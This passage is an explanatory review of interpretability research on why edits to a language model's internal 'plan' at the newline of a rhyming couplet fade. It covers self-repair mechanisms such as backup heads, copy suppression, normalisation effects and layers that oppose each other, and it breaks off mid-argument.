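# Self-repair and the fading of single-position edits to planned content in language models

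## Editing a planned word and watching the edit fade

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. Some kinds of text seem to require planning further ahead. For example, a line of verse that has to end on a particular sound is easier to finish well if the ending is chosen before the words leading up to it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have been testing whether language models plan this way. They make a plan edit, which is a change to the model's internal state at one token early in the line, and check whether a word several tokens later changes too. Often the later word stays the same, even when the edit has clearly altered the internal state or the very next token. This failure is called fading, and its cause is hard to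 identify because several different mechanisms could leave the later word unchanged.

The usual test case is the rhyming couplet. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives a model a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A suitable second line would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The last word of the first line sets the rhyme. The newline after it is also a token, so the model has an internal state there before it writes any of the second line. The rhyming word comes an average of eight tokens after the newline.

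The Qwen3 and Llama-3 models treat the comma and the newline as a single token, while Gemma-3 splits them in two. An edit one token before the newline therefore falls on "fright" in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but on the comma in Gemma-3.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could produce the rhyme. It could improvise, writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing candidate endings first and writing toward one of them. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their method represents part of the model's internal activity as features, which are learned units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Only a few features are active at once. Those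 for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the two lines. Suppressing them and injecting a feature for "green" changed the model's prediction for the final word, but only when the researchers made the edit at the newline. That result made the newline the standard place to look for a plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal word. In backward planning, it uses those representations to choose the words in between, such as a phrase that leads naturally to "rabbit". They treat a successful plan edit as evidence of forward planning, because if changing an early state changes a later word in a predictable way, the early state influenced that word. A failed edit is much weaker evidence that the early state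 played no role, because of how information travels inside the model.

### How information gets from the newline to the rhyme

These models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a vector, which in Gemma-3-27B is a list of 5,376 numbers. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token itself, and each layer (Gemma-3-27B has 62) adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$ is

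$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $a_t^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m_t^l$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small neural network. The MLP reads only the stream at its own position. The attention part reads the stream at position $t$ and at all earlier positions, which makes attention the only route inside the model from one token to another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

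An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. From the stream at each position a head computes a key and a value, and from the stream at the current position it computes a query. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that position gets. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current position's stream:

$$h_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, W_V x_i$$

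Here $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$, $A_{t,i}$ is the attention weight from $t$ to $i$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices for reading from and writing to the stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model samples a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process at the next position.

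Attention never runs backwards, so nothing in line two can change what the model computed at the newline, including the keys and values at each layer. Software usually stores these keys and values instead of recomputing them. Every later token can read them in a single step, the eighth as well as the first. A particular head may attend mostly to nearby tokens, but the architecture does not require the signal to pass from one token to the next, so it need not weaken with distance.

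An edit at the newline can reach the rhyme in three ways. A head at the end of the line can attend to the newline and read the altered value. Earlier heads can copy the value to tokens in the middle of the line, where later heads can read it. The edit can also change the first word of the line, which constrains the words after it because it is now part of the text.

The model can also bypass the edit by re-reading. A head at the end of the line can attend directly to "fright" and get the rhyme from there, with no plan stored in between. Ma and Rui conclude that most of the models they tested rely on the rhyme word in this way throughout the line. Editing the plan at the newline does not change the keys and values at "fright". If researchers edit the stream only after layer 20, the keys and values that the newline produced in layers 1 to 20 also remain unchanged, and later tokens can still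 read them.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, an average, or its output on an unrelated prompt. The last method is called resample ablation, and McGrath and colleagues drew their replacements from 15 other prompts. On the couplet, one could zero the output of a single attention layer at the newline and see whether the model still ends the line with "night".

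Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state the same model had on a different prompt. Ma and Rui run the model on "She felt a sudden sense of fear," and copy the state at the last word into a run on the version that ends in "fright". One patched run ended "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" instead of "fright". A position and layer form a planning site if patching there substantially redirects the rhyme in this way.

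A patch also disturbs the model, and that alone might disrupt a rhyme. Ma and Rui tested this by inserting a vector of zeros at the last word of line one, and separately a state from a sentence about the weather. In both cases, the lines almost never ended in the target rhyme. So their patches worked because of the content of the inserted state.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the stream during generation. Maar and colleagues build theirs from averages. They collect first lines belonging to one rhyme family, such as "-ing", and first lines belonging to another, such as "-ight", record the stream at the same position in all of them, and take the difference of the two means:

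$$s = 1.5 \times (\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

They add $s$ at only one token. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the model Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the "-ight" vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The edit changed both the rhyme and words before it, as one would expect if the model writes toward a planned ending. Injecting a feature, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "green", is also steering, but the direction comes from a learned feature instead of a difference of means.

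What a null result can mean depends on the method. A patch inserts a state that the model itself produced, so its size and form are plausible by construction. With steering, the researcher picks the direction and strength, and either can be wrong. The multiplier of 1.5 is one such choice. Maar and colleagues found that 1 often worked, but slightly larger values had a more consistent effect.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

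A component can influence a word by adding to that word's logit or by changing what other components do. McGrath and colleagues separate the two using definitions from causal inference. Let $u$ be the prompt, $Y$ the word's logit, $Z$ the component's output, $z$ its ordinary value on that prompt and $z'$ the value the experimenter puts in its place. Let $M$ be all the other internal values, and $m(u)$ their values in the unedited run. The expression $do(Z=z')$ means setting $Z$ to $z'$, whatever the model would have computed.

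The total effect is the full change in the logit when everything downstream is free to respond:

$$TE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

The direct effect is the change when everything else stays at its unedited value:

$$DE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

The indirect effect reverses the arrangement. The component keeps its ordinary value, and the other internal values take the ones they have under the ablation, written $\tilde{m}$:

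$$IE = Y(u \mid do(Z=z,\, M=\tilde{m})) - Y(u)$$

The direct effect is cheap to compute because the stream is a sum. As long as the final rescaling factor $\sigma$ stays fixed, each layer's output makes its own separate contribution to the logits. Replacing an attention output $a$ with $\tilde{a}$ then shifts them by

$$DE = \frac{\tilde{a} - a}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U$$

where $G$ is a learned scaling and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and one reads off the entry for the word in question.

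Suppose a head at the last position before the rhyme adds 3 to the logit of "night". If we ablate the head and hold everything else fixed, the logit drops by 3, which is the head's direct effect. If we let the later layers respond, the logit might drop by only 1 because later components make up the other 2. This is self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect when later attention layers take over. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, self-repair made up for roughly 70% of the loss.

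"Night" can also remain the output without any repair. Suppose a second head adds 3 to the logit for "night" whether or not the first head is ablated. The ablation then lowers the logit by the full 3, so the total and direct effects are equal, but "night" may still have the highest logit because of the second head's contribution. The logits and individual contributions distinguish this case from the previous one, though the output word alone does not. The term "active compensation" applies only to the previous case, in which a later component changes its contribution because of the edit.

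McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the output's token position can affect it directly, since anything at another position has to pass through at least one attention head. A plan edit at the newline can therefore directly affect only the logits for the first word of line two, and its effect on the rhyme, some eight tokens later, is entirely indirect. Once the model is free to write, the edited and unedited runs also soon contain different words and can't be compared word by word. So researchers on rhyme mostly measure total effect more roughly, by sampling many second lines and counting how many end in the rhyme that the edit was meant to produce.

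### The rhyme that did not move

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the newline edit on Gemma 2 2B, an open model far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, injecting features much as Lindsey and colleagues had. The model received three lines of a poem and had to write the fourth. Steering at the newline made the injected word, "around", the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme six words later. For example, the line "Around the town, she went about" starts with the injected word but still ends with the rhyme the poem called for.

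The edit had a very large effect on the first word, which the newline can affect directly, and almost none on the last, which it can affect only through attention or through the text. Jacopin's code recomputed the whole text for each new token and reapplied the edit at the newline each time, so the attention heads could still attend to the altered newline when the model generated the rhyme.

There are four candidate explanations, and more than one may hold in the same model:

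- Active compensation: later heads and layers responded to the edit by changing their own contributions, and those changes pushed the output back toward the original rhyme.
- No plan stored there: the model kept no choice of rhyme at the newline for later tokens to use, so the edit had nothing to redirect.
- A second copy: the same information was also available elsewhere, for instance at the last word of line one, and its contribution from there was enough to settle the rhyme with or without the edit.
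- A faulty edit: the newline did hold a plan, but the edit used the wrong direction, layer or strength and left that plan intact.

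## How later heads, MLP layers and normalisation compensate

Research on active compensation predates the rhyme experiments and mostly concerns a simpler situation, with no plan and no gap of several tokens between the edit and the output. Researchers remove a component's output at the position where the model is about to write the measured word, then record how later components change their contributions to that word. These experiments show how the later parts of a model can change an edit's effect, and roughly by how much. But most of them remove a signal, while steering adds one, and some of the mechanisms behave differently in the two cases.

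### Backup heads and copy suppression

Researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) identified heads that attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit, which they called name mover heads. When the researchers ablated those heads, other heads in later layers, which became known as backup name mover heads, started copying the name.

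Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that on more varied text, the backup heads copy names in the intact model too. The term "backup" is therefore not quite right, since it suggests spare parts that sit idle until something breaks. On this task, though, the backup heads mostly don't copy names while the name movers are working.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that attends to earlier occurrences of the word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and this head subtracts 1. If we ablate the name movers, the residual stream no longer favours "Mary", so the head stops attending to that name in particular and its subtraction disappears. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3. This smaller drop looks like repair, even though no other component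 has started copying the name.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes the network less likely to depend on any single part. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

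That model was a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. McGrath and colleagues used the 1,209 factual prompts in the Counterfact dataset. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They measured each layer's importance at the last token in two ways, by the layer's direct effect on the logit of the top word and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

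Ablation gave a smaller number than the other measure in most layers and on most prompts, and the two barely correlated. One would expect ablation to give the larger number, because it removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depended on it.

McGrath and colleagues ran each prompt once untouched and recorded every layer's direct effect, then resample-ablated one layer and repeated the measurements. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 increased its contribution substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The MLP layers kept the same overall pattern at a smaller scale. Several of them had been pushing the top word down, which the researchers call erasure, and they now pushed it down less.

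For ablating the attention output of layer $k$, they add up all the later changes into one compensatory effect:

$$CE(\tilde{a}^k, u) = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta DE(a^l, u, \tilde{a}^k) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta DE(m^l, u, \tilde{a}^k)$$

Here $\Delta DE$ is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the untouched run. The first sum covers later attention layers, and the second covers MLP layers from $k$ onward, because a layer's MLP comes after its attention. For each prompt, the researchers then compared this total with the direct effect that the ablation had removed.

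The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Prompts on which layer 23 had contributed more also showed proportionally more compensation. The slope of the fitted line, rather than this percentage, shows how much of the loss the model recovered. The slope was below one at every layer past 13, consistent with the recovery of roughly 70% in the middle layers.

The source of the compensation depended on which layer was ablated. After ablations in early layers, most of the change was in later attention layers, which is the Hydra effect in the strict sense. By layer 22, the MLP response predicted compensation better than the attention response did. At layer 23, where compensation was most regular, nearly all of it came from MLP layers erasing less, and very little came from attention heads taking over from other heads.

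Attention layer 20 restored part of the logit that layer 18 had provided, but McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether it also restored the information that layer 18 would have passed on to later layers. They note that finding out would require experiments with several ablations at once. The question matters for planned content because a plan is supposed to work by passing information to later components.

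### Erasure and self-repair as equations

Erasure and self-repair can both hide an ablation completely, and McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how they differ. The input is $u$, a component outputs $x = u$, and the final output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ stands for everything downstream. They ask which functions $f$ leave $y$ unchanged when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero. There are two simple answers:

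$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

With erasure, $y$ is always zero because the downstream part cancels whatever the component writes, so removing $x$ makes no difference. With self-repair, $y$ equals $u$ with or without the ablation. The component supplies $u$ in the untouched run, and the downstream part supplies it after the ablation.

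In practice, erasure is only partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$, leaving $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The early component's direct effect was $x$, so by the usual accounting the model has repaired $0.7x$, an effect they call anti-erasure.

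### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether self-repair also happens when a researcher removes one attention head on ordinary training data. They define it for each token as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If a helpful head is removed and the logit falls by more than its direct effect, the formula gives a negative number. Rushing and Nanda treat that as damage to later components, which is a separate matter from repair.

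They resample-ablated every head of the open model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, then did the same for other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Because a typical head has a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, they looked most closely at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many later-layer heads in every model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average, so removing a head still did some harm.

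Self-repair also varied widely from one token to the next, even in two Pythia-410M heads that showed it clearly on average. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better on that token with the head removed. Another head had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect had no visible relationship to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule. We therefore can't infer much about a particular prompt from an average such as McGrath and colleagues' 70%.

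### Repair by normalisation

Some of the repair came from the final normalisation (LayerNorm or its simpler variant, RMSNorm) and required no change in any head or neuron. This step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the length of the stream vector, so an ablation that changes the stream also changes $S$.

Take a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else comes after it. Write $r$ for the final stream, $w$ for the direction that produces the correct token's logit, and $\Delta h$ for the change in the head's output. Before the ablation the logit is $r \cdot w / S$. Afterwards it is $(r + \Delta h) \cdot w / S'$. Subtracting one from the other gives

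$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If the stream gets shorter, $S/S'$ is above one, and the first term raises the original logit. For example, if the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the stream's length makes up for nearly two fifths of the loss.

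Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. Heads tend to write in a direction that the stream already points in, so removing a head's output reduces the stream's length, and substituting its output on unrelated text is unlikely to restore it. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head mattered most. The stream got shorter on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head's output had been increasing it.

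Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged after capping each token's value between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the earlier example, where a head loses 0.5 and gets 0.3 back, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the repair. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists and warn against reading it as a precise measurement.

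This kind of repair matters less for a rhyme than its size suggests. Dividing by a different $S'$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor (apart from a fixed offset in some models), which changes the model's confidence but not which word has the highest logit. If an edit has put "fear" ahead of "night" in the final stream, the last normalisation step will not reverse that order.

### Anti-erasure in a few neurons

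Rushing and Nanda traced the MLP part of the repair to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens where that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron with the largest share of the repair. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, an effect called anti-erasure. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so these neurons had been partly offsetting the rest of the layer.

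A small number of neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the best neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that contributed most varied from token to token. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Around 40% of the final layer's neurons also changed slightly in one direction or the other, and most of those changes cancelled out.

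Repair is hard to switch off in advance because the neurons that carry it out on one prompt may not be the ones that respond on the next.

### Why a model would repair itself

No component is missing in an ordinary run, so the ability to compensate for a missing one doesn't help a model there. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that it may help during training, if updates occasionally break a component and the network learns to work without it.

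Rushing and Nanda also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the error in its current estimate of the output. Several heads can do the same job, such as copying a name. The first head to read the signal for that job does it, and probably also writes something that marks it as done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains in the stream without the marker, so a later head does the job. Self-repair would then be a side effect of how the model normally works.

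The backup name movers fit this account. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads also began copying names, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal. Some heads also perform less of their usual function when their own output is already in the stream.

Rushing and Nanda also give a good deal of evidence against iterative inference. Anecdotally, induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and heads that simply attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. Some tasks also depend on circuits in which one head prepares the input for another, and a model is unlikely to have copies of a whole circuit at many depths. If models use a specialised circuit like this to choose a rhyme and store it at the newline, iterative inference gives no particular reason to expect later layers to rebuild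 the rhyme.

Much of what looks like repair may be a model behaving oddly, because ablation produces internal states that may not occur on any real text. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that the repair was purposeful, and changed their minds about part of it when they found the normalisation effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this possibility in a vision model, using controls that disturb the network as much as the ablation does, and in the same place, but are unrelated to what the removed block had computed. Compensation depended on the content of the block, and the size of the disturbance did not account for it. This is some evidence that the repair is more than odd behaviour, though it does not come from a language model.

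### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, went back to the Mary and John task and separated the mechanisms. They measure the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, and split the harm that an ablation does into four parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, and $H$ is how far the score falls. $R$ is the release of copy suppression, or how much less the suppressing heads subtract. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

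After the ten most important name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, were ablated, the model made up for 0.97 logits. The other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of that and released suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. As more heads were removed, the other components' response became the main source of repair. Past about 140 heads, normalisation slightly increased the damage.

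They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. For each model, they chose an ablation that removed a similar amount of direct contribution. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Fall in the score (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
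| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the score rose. The three smallest models more than compensated for the damage, and the two largest compensated for about a third of it.

Part of the reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the untouched 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final score. In the 12B model they subtract about 0.2, or 5%. Gupta and colleagues think that small models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers, and that suppression later corrects this overshoot. They saw the overshoot in the four smaller models but not in the two larger ones. They didn't manipulate it, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

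The larger models still compensate to some degree. When Gupta and colleagues froze the responding heads of the 12B model at their ordinary outputs, the score fell by 0.88 logits instead of 0.58. In that model 34 heads respond, compared with one in the 1B model, and some of their changes may cancel each other.

Pythia-6.9B restored 32% here, while Chinchilla, at about the same size, restored roughly 70%. The two experiments differ in the task, the model family and whether the researchers removed heads or whole layers, so neither figure necessarily applies to a rhyming model. The trend with size comes from one templated task, though Gupta and colleagues also found it in a second model family, OPT. If the trend holds more widely, compensation should be a weaker explanation for fading in large models than in small ones.

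### A standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose the signal all the time, and an ablation removes what they were opposing. In their account, self-repair is therefore not a reaction to the loss.

An ablation gives one data point, with the component either present or absent, and that isn't enough to tell a switch from a proportional response. So Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for one fact. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that carried a little over half of the verdict, and set them to

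$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which statement it is, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

They then measured how much each later neuron or direction $r$ supported the original verdict at each strength. If repair works like a switch, this should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough, and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

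$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, and 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights because they opposed the signal. The other 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two new ones to within about 9% of each direction's range. The 52-to-16 split may not be typical, because the researchers chose directions that write words about truth and falsehood.

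In the unedited Gemma model, one counterweight neuron lowered the correct verdict by 1.42 logits on true statements. When the researchers gave the main neurons the opposite statement's values, the same neuron raised the original verdict by 0.47 logits. That neuron alone restored 17% of what the swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. The strongest counterweight in Llama did far less, so the amount of opposition differs a lot between the two models.

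This account would explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because a zero or resample ablation sets $\lambda$ to an unknown value that differs from prompt to prompt. Ahmad and colleagues go further and claim that self-repair has a single explanation after all. Their main evidence is narrow for such a broad claim, since it comes from one true-or-false task read at one token, although they also checked the heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

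A counterweight still counts as active compensation, because the edit changes its contribution. It reduces small and large edits by the same fraction, whereas a switch would act only on large ones.

### When the edit adds a signal

Steering leaves the original state in place, so we should reconsider what each mechanism would do to an added vector.

In the toy equations, steering makes the component output $x = u + s$, where $s$ is the added signal. The erasure function $f = -x$ cancels this whole output, including $s$. The self-repair function gives $y = 2u + s$, since it supplies a second $u$ whenever $x$ differs from $u$. McGrath and colleagues wrote it only for the case where $x$ is missing, and it has no sensible interpretation here. Backup heads raise the same problem, because they take over when a signal is missing, and after steering the original signal is still present.

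Copy suppression does act on a signal that is present, but the head needs an earlier occurrence of the word to attend to. It could therefore work against an injected rhyme word only if the poem has already used that word.

The effect of the final normalisation can reverse. A large added vector tends to make the stream longer, so the rescaling factor $S/S'$ drops below one and every logit shrinks, including those that favour the original answer. Ahmad and colleagues observed this on true statements in Gemma and Qwen, where the factor fell to 0.93 and 0.89 at the strongest setting, which pushed the main neurons far past the opposite statement's values. Across the three models they audited, normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights they checked. They note that their results don't contradict Rushing and Nanda, whose ablations made the stream shorter.

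In one experiment, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. A head in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium contributed less as they added more of its own output. They call such heads self-repressing. Other heads contributed more, and some showed both effects. So an added signal can be opposed or reinforced, depending on which heads read it.

The most direct evidence on added signals comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without any ablation. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to partly oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs are vectors of the same length, the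 second cancels a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 didn't show this effect, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model.

They then changed how strongly one layer's output reached the next. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more, while removing it shifted the next layer's output somewhat in the direction of what was missing, most clearly in early layers. Between these two settings, the response was nearly linear. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar effect with single neurons, and this result covers amplification as well as removal.

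When neighbouring layers oppose each other, the later layer cancels some directions of the earlier layer's output and amplifies others. A layer acts roughly like a matrix on small changes to its input, and the matrix's eigenvalues describe its effect in different directions. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer completely cancels an addition in that direction, 0 means that it leaves the addition unchanged, and 0.5 means that it increases it by 50%. Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 strongest directions in the previous layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5.

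Newlines are among the tokens where neighbouring layers oppose each other most, which matters for rhyme experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other at a newline, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Patrawala and colleagues think this is because the meaning of a newline depends heavily on the text before it. But the count covers everything the layers write at a newline, so it doesn't show that they cancel information about a coming rhyme.

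Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction is why steering often needs a very strong vector. The next layer's ability to oppose a signal starts to weaken once the signal is more than twice its normal size. Ahmad and colleagues saw something similar, with most counterweights levelling off once the main neurons went past the opposite statement's values. A strong enough edit might therefore persist where a moderate one fades. Neither group tested this by steering a model toward a different word. Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's own output rather than adding a direction they had chosen. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, but leave that experiment to future work.

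## The case that compensation makes plan edits fade

Compensation can make a plan edit fade without fully cancelling it, because researchers score the edit by the word at the end of the line, and the original word only has to stay ahead of the other candidates. In an example with invented numbers, "night" leads "appear", the best word in the new rhyme family, by 3 logits. Without compensation, the edit would lower the logit for "night" by 4, putting it 1 behind. If later components restore 70% of that loss, the share found in the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, the logit for "night" falls by only 1.2 and it still leads by 1.8.

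More generally, if the word leads by $L$, the edit would cost it $D$ and repair restores a share $\rho$, the word survives whenever

$$\rho > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

In the example, any repair above 25% is enough to keep "night" ahead. Even the 32% that Gupta and colleagues measured in the largest Pythia models would do so. To succeed against 70% repair, an edit would initially have to lower the logit of "night" by more than 10.

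This argument works best when the model always writes its top-scoring word. Most rhyme experiments sample many lines instead, and then partial repair leaves a trace. If "night" and "appear" are the only candidates and the model samples them in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of "night" is $1/(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$:

| Illustrative case | Lead of "night" (logits) | Chance of "night" |
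|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 95% |
| Edit, no repair | −1.0 | 27% |
| Edit, 32% repaired | 0.3 | 57% |
| Edit, 70% repaired | 1.8 | 86% |

With 70% repair, the share of lines ending in "appear" still roughly triples, from 5% to 14%, and a few hundred samples would be enough to detect the change. Jacopin counted redirected rhymes in six ways after steering at the newline and found none. If compensation alone explains that result, it must have been nearly complete. This isn't impossible in a small model, since the Pythia models up to 1.4 billion parameters more than made up for their losses on the Mary and John task. But the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, which is close in size to Gemma 2 2B, restored only 46%.

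### Three routes back to the original rhyme

Compensation could act at the newline itself. If a researcher edits the stream there after layer 20, the layers above still run at that position. They can cancel part of the edit, or restore the original rhyme, before they produce the keys and values that later tokens attend to. This is plausible because Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other especially often at newlines.

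After an edit at layer 20, three later attention heads in Gemma-3-27B could still copy the rhyme from "fright", the last word of line one, into the newline. Ma and Rui found that these heads attend almost entirely to that word from the newline. Two are in layer 28, with attention weights of about 0.97 and 0.95, and one is in layer 30, with a weight of about 0.99. But a head that already puts 99% of its attention on a word can hardly increase it. If the head delivers the same information with or without the edit, it supplies a second copy of the rhyme rather than actively compensating. Other heads in layers 28 to 36 had weights between 0.35 and 0.55, so their attention has more room to increase.

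When Ma and Rui replaced the output of a single head at the newline, the rhyme did not measurably change. Replacing the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word also did almost nothing, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of the lines. This jump could occur because the remaining heads made up for the first few replacements, or because several heads carried the same information and the remaining ones were sufficient without changing. The rhyme rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

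Jacopin's experiment on small open models tests compensation at the newline more directly. Jacopin replaced the newline's state at every layer, so no later layer at that position could restore the original state, and the rhyme still almost never changed.

Compensation could also happen at later tokens. In the unedited run, the newline and the word "fright" both point to the same rhyme. After the edit they conflict, and heads near the end of the line might draw more heavily on "fright". This could happen without any specialised mechanism, because a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the newline, 0.3 to "fright" and 0.1 to everything else. Each weight is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, where the score measures how well the query matches the key. If the edit lowers the newline's score by 1, the weights become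 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so the head reads more from "fright" even though neither the query nor anything at "fright" has changed.

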